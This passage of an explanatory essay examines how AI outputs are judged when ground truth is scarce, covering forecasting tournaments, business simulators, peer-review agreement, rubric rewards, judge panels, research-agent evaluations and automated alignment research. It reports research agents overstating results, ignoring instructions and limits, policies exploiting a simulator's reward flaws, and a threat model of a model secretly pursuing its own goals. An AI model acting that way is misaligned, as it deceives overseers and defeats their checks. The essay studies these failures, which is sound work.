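| Best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship. The best model ordered about 79 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60 per cent for the best human forecaster. The human evaluators were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. The managers judged pairs of projects from the same information as the models, while the investors ranked all 30 projects without access to technology. Combining the judgements of people, or of people and models, was no more accurate than using the best single model.

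The 870 comparisons rest on only 30 project outcomes, so the best model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Picking the best of several models after seeing the results also somewhat inflates its score. But several models beat every human evaluator, which is hard to explain by luck in picking one winner. The tournament's models are also more than a generation behind the current ones.

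The tournament tests foresight, not learning, because the models received no training on the results. It does suggest that crowdfunding campaigns could be a source of training data. Each campaign ends within weeks, and thousands of them could supply the many comparable outcomes that a single company lacks. A model trained on these outcomes would learn what attracts backers, which is only part of what makes a business last.

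### What a simulated profit leaves out

Training in a simulator would give a strategist as many outcomes as it needed, but those outcomes would depend on the designers' theory of business. In CEO-Bench, customers subscribe when a product's quality exceeds the minimum they accept at its price, and competitors regularly raise that minimum. A policy trained there would learn to win under these rules. CEO-Bench avoids using language models to play the company's partners because in an earlier test, Vending-Bench, a simulated supplier could reward an agent for making unrealistic promises, and a policy would soon exploit that error. Fixed rules remove this weakness, but they don't show how the furniture maker's real rivals would respond.

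The simulators also use a fixed definition of success. CEO-Bench scores a company by its cash after 500 days, so one that saves money on day 499 by neglecting its product looks better than one that invests in the following year. Some of the best scores in FM-Bench came from models that cut slow-paying investments as the end approached, which is sensible in a game with a known last day but harmful in a company that plans to keep operating. FM-Bench combines trophies, financial value and squad value into one score, using weights that its designers adjusted until simple test programs ranked in a sensible order. Different weights could rank the same clubs differently.

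Even when models are judged by profit, the better choice can depend on whose profit is counted. In CEO Arena, Sol improved its own firm's result over the fixed rule by slightly more than Astra did. But replacing the rule with Sol lowered the combined result of all eight firms by about $90,000, while replacing it with Astra raised it by about $467,000. On these figures, a shareholder in only the model's firm would prefer Sol, but an investor who owned all eight firms would prefer Astra.

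In a simulator, researchers can at least find out what caused a loss by changing one decision and running the company again. A real expansion can't be rerun. If it loses money, one director may blame the assumption about rivals' prices and want to close the shops, while another may think the losses have gained the company a foothold worth keeping, and the accounts are consistent with both views.

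## Work whose quality experts dispute

Two directors may still disagree in ten years about a company's loss-making foreign shops if one values growth and the other safety, because sales figures can't settle which matters more. Other disputes come from mistakes, such as a reviewer skipping a page or misreading a table. The usual remedy is to average the experts' scores. This cancels out random mistakes when the experts share a standard, but when their standards differ, it can reward work that none of them would have chosen.

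### How far reviewers agree

Scientific peer review offers a long record of experts judging the same work independently. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. One of their measures of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The average kappa across the studies was 0.17. If two reviewers each accept half of the manuscripts, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and with a kappa of 0.17 they agree on only 58.5 per cent. Larger studies tended to report less agreement, so the average may overstate how much reviewers agree.

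Whole committees also disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees accepting a quarter at random would have disagreed on 37.5 per cent, so agreement beyond chance (kappa) was about 0.33.

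*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) casts doubt on the idea that reviewers disagree mainly because some value novelty and others value care. It studied PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only accuracy, and found agreement of 0.193 on a similar scale. Agreement hardly improved in the second or third round of review. Unless the reviewers ignored their instructions, they mostly disagreed about whether the work was right, not whether it was important.

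If such disagreement is random, more reviewers will help. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Bornmann and colleagues' other main estimate of r is about 0.34. At that level, the average of three reviewers' scores would have a reliability of 0.61, and the average of ten would have a reliability of 0.84. High reliability means that another ten reviewers would give similar averages, but those averages could still be wrong.

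### Experts who disagree consistently

Experts seem to disagree about business ideas in a different way. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi et al., 2026), experts scored about 300 product ideas that AI systems had derived from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in the relevant field and used a shared scoring guide with six dimensions, including technical validity and market size.

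The experts' exact scores often agreed no better than chance. For ideas based on language technology, agreement was 0.48 on market size and 0.33 on innovativeness, but −0.23 on whether users needed the product. A negative figure means less agreement than chance would produce.

Hirota and colleagues argue that the disagreement is structured, partly because experts agreed more about which ideas were above average. This comparison is weaker than it looks. To measure overlap, they divided the number of ideas both experts favoured by the number at least one favoured. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on this measure but zero on the other. Some of the reported overlaps are close to 0.33, though one reaches 0.71.

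The better evidence comes from their language model judges. One judge received only the scoring guide, another also received up to nine scores from other experts, and a third received up to nine from the expert whose verdict it had to predict. The judge with only the guide often did little better than chance, so the guide evidently left much undecided. The judge with the expert's own scores usually matched that expert better than the judge with other experts' scores.

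Some of this advantage could come from learning how strict each expert is, which matters little in group-based training. If one director gives every memo a point less than the others would, subtracting the group's mean removes the difference, provided that the same director grades the whole group. But personalised judges were also better at picking out the ideas that an expert favoured, scoring 0.714 on technical validity against 0.594 for the aggregate judge. Strictness alone doesn't easily explain that, so the experts probably had their own consistent standards. Hirota and colleagues tested only predictions of scores and did not train a policy with these judges.

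### A plan that nobody ranks first

Suppose three directors of the furniture maker score four plans out of 10.

| Plan | Growth director | Safety director | Brand director | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open ten shops | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B: sell through local retailers | 3 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| C: open one luxurious shop | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| D: open two shops and a website | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Plan D has the highest average, although no director ranks it first. With the average as the reward, D gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other plans get −0.58 each. Training therefore makes the model less likely to produce any director's favourite.

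That may be what the company wants, because each director prefers D to the other two directors' favourites. But if the growth director is right about the market, training moves the policy away from the best plan. Adding more directors with the same mix of views would not correct this.

If the policy never proposes D, the remaining averages are equal, so it learns nothing from them. Majority votes don't help either, because two directors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the reward is the share of comparisons a plan wins, as in Tong and colleagues' work on research ideas, each plan gets 0.5 and every advantage is again zero.

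The company could instead decide whose priorities apply before anyone grades the plans. For example, it could state in a request that the board wants growth, and use a judge fitted to the growth director's grading to supply the reward. The policy could then learn all three standards without blending them. The owners would still have to choose between growth and safety, because no training method can make that decision for them.

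### Writing the standard down

Developers often try to make a standard explicit by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that give a separate score for each aspect of quality from finer ones that ask only yes-or-no questions. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, express the reward from a yes-or-no rubric as a weighted sum:

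reward = w_1 × g_1 + w_2 × g_2 + … + w_m × g_m

Here g_k is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is that criterion's weight. A rubric for the furniture maker's memos might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Sound memo | Memo with the hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even figures are correct | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses how rivals will respond | 4 | Yes | Yes |
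| States how much cash the plan may need | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a clear decision | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 8 | 10 |

The flawed memo wins because it discusses rivals' prices, even though it wrongly predicts that those prices will not change. The judge has applied every criterion correctly. A stricter criterion could require evidence for the forecast, which would probably catch the most careless memos. But a judge could only check whether the forecast was right by knowing what rivals were going to do.

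A rubric does make some disputes easier to handle. Directors who give different overall scores may find that they agree on every criterion and differ only on how much weight to give the cash estimate. They can then agree on a weight, or use different weights for different purposes.

A weighted sum also works poorly when the value of one choice depends on another. Suppose low prices pay off only in large shops and normal prices only in small ones. The criterion "low prices" then needs a positive weight for large shops and a negative weight for small ones, so no single weight works for both. Whoever writes the criteria could add "prices suit the size of the shop", but only after discovering the connection. Some of what experts recognise may be hard to put into criteria, as the success of models trained directly on journal tiers suggests.

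Badly chosen criteria can be worse than none. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a test that covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time without a rubric but only 42.9 per cent with criteria it had written from the question alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8 per cent when it saw sample answers before writing the criteria, and to 73.3 per cent with a longer procedure:

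1. The model proposes criteria after reading eight sample answers.
2. It splits any criterion that more than two of the answers meet into narrower ones.
3. It discards criteria that repeat others, or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's.
4. The program sets the weights so that related criteria don't count several times over.

On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the gain was smaller, from 67.1 to 73.7 per cent. The procedure also assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, so it could discard a criterion for a quality the stronger model lacks.

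Gupta and Joshi report similar differences in training. A model trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, while one trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0. In another study they cite, reversing the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, but leaving some criteria out did much less harm. The rubric's author therefore has to know in general which errors are important, though they do not have to spot them in each answer.

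### Panels of judges

Using several language models as judges might seem to provide the independent opinions that averaging needs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

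effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On two related sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel.

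Kohli counted the answer that 100 people chose most often as correct, and a third of the questions came from those on which people disagreed most. On such questions, an answer that models agree on may be reasonable even if a narrow human majority chose another. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models make similar judgments than that those judgments are wrong. The similarity is still a problem for training, because if a policy finds an answer that one judge overrates, the other judges will probably overrate it too.

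The same arithmetic applies to a rubric. If nine criteria are equally informative and their errors correlate at 0.391, Shen and colleagues' bound on the chance of a wrong verdict is the same as for about 2.2 criteria with uncorrelated errors.

Disagreement between judges can be more useful than their average score. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with two judges that scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Their method, RaRE, changes the reward in two ways.

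It gives more weight to a confident judge. The program reads the probability that the judge assigned to each possible score and calculates the average score and its variance. The judge's weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge is certain that a memo deserves 4, while the other is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their average scores are 4 and 3, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is (4 + 1.5) / 1.5, or about 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

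RaRE also excludes answers on which the judges differ too much. In the main medical experiments, the limit was a gap of 30 per cent of the scale. If the second judge were certain that the memo deserved 2, the gap would be half the scale, and the program would replace the memo's reward with the mean of the remaining group, so the memo's advantage would be zero.

| Training reward | Score on HealthBench |
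|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Plain average of two judges | 0.307 |
| Plain average, ignoring disputed answers | 0.347 |
| RaRE with both changes | 0.364 |

Ignoring disputed answers helped, although it removed only about 5 per cent of all answers. On difficult science questions with known answers, the gain over the best single judge was tiny, from 40.6 to 41.2 per cent. The medical result has a weakness, because GPT-4o-mini supplied the final scores and was also one of the two training judges in the best version. However, training with GPT-4o-mini alone gave no special advantage, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

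Both judges in that version also favoured longer answers. When either judge was used alone to train a model, answers grew from about 1,600 characters to around 4,000. Ignoring the answers they disagree on can't correct this preference, because both judges share it.

When experts have good reasons to dispute work, the method may leave very little to learn from. For the three directors, a 30 per cent limit would exclude plans A, B and C and keep only D. Every reward would then equal D's score, so every advantage would be zero. Training would no longer penalise each director's favourite, but the policy would learn nothing about the plans that the board most needs to discuss.

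### Open-ended research

Research adds the difficulty that nobody can write a full list of criteria in advance, since part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues also wanted to avoid relying on ordinary peer review, whose verdicts vary so much. They used what they call shadow evaluations:

1. The authors of an unpublished paper write down their research question without hinting at promising approaches.
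2. An AI agent gets the question, computing resources and several days to write a paper of its own.
3. The original authors review the result as they would a conference submission.

The answer to each question can't be in the agent's training data or on the web, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and credits for experiments.

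The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

| Failure | What the agents did |
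|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Dropped good hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, then presented the failures as findings |
| Uncreative response to criticism | Added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments |
| Poor backtracking | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards |
| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of the budget for model calls unspent; one planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five |
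| Drifting from instructions | Ignored rules on exploration and reviews, and exceeded the nine-page limit |

Recognising the errors was not enough to correct them. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts later made. For example, both the AI and the human reviews criticised the hand-picked traits in the persona paper. But the AI reviews listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. To improve research, an evaluator has to rank faults by seriousness as well as find them.

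The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. It might therefore serve as a reward for training, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might reject everything. In that case its J would be zero. Having it review the human authors' papers as well would help show which is true.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed at research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Its members still disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early idea. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and say they would like people with opposing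 views to join future evaluations.

Newer models may do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure.

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents a task with a measurable result, which was to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

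The agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Owen and Bye could tell because they had measured the improvement, but a reviewer of a strategy memo or a theoretical argument often has only the write-up to go on. Agents in the shadow evaluations tended to do the opposite, abandoning attractive claims and hedging the rest. But a reward based on the write-up alone would give agents a reason to overstate.

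### When an error may appear only after harm

In most research, a wrong verdict is a setback that later work can correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is not a safe assumption in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe:

1. Researchers can't test a powerful model by giving it real opportunities to cause serious harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
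2. People or agents combine this evidence into an overall estimate of the chance that the new model is secretly pursuing its own goals.
3. If the estimate is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.
4. The deployed model then helps to assess its successor.

The estimate can be wrong even when each study is sound. Suppose three studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1 per cent. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance is 10 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden dependencies like this to be common when copies of one model, all trained for human approval, do much of the research.

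They see two main ways to train agents for this work. One is to train them on tasks that people can check and rely on them to generalise. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become good at predicting something else.

The other route is scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided. Two models might debate a safety claim until the dispute narrowed to one point a person could assess. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of these smaller questions would still divide experts, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated. Breaking up the problem still helps if people judge the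 parts better than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they do in alignment research.

A more optimistic view predates their paper. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that much alignment research "looks like normal science", which people have a good record of evaluating. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith is especially hopeful about work that researchers can check with experiments and formal methods. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* adds that evaluating research is generally easier than producing it, and that people need only align a system capable enough to make more progress than they can.

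This is a good reply for many individual studies. If an agent claims that a training method makes today's models cheat less, other researchers can run the method and count how often the models cheat. The method that Anthropic's agents had found for weak-to-strong training reportedly failed in production, and it did not take a catastrophe to reveal the failure. Developers could use many such results as rewards.

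This reply is weaker for the final safety estimate, which applies those results to a model more capable than any that researchers have tested. Carlsmith also accepts that some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can test their methods on current models. If the next model is only slightly more capable, the first failures may be mild enough to learn from, as they are in other fields. If it is much more capable, researchers could discover that the estimate was wrong only when the harm it was supposed to prevent occurs.
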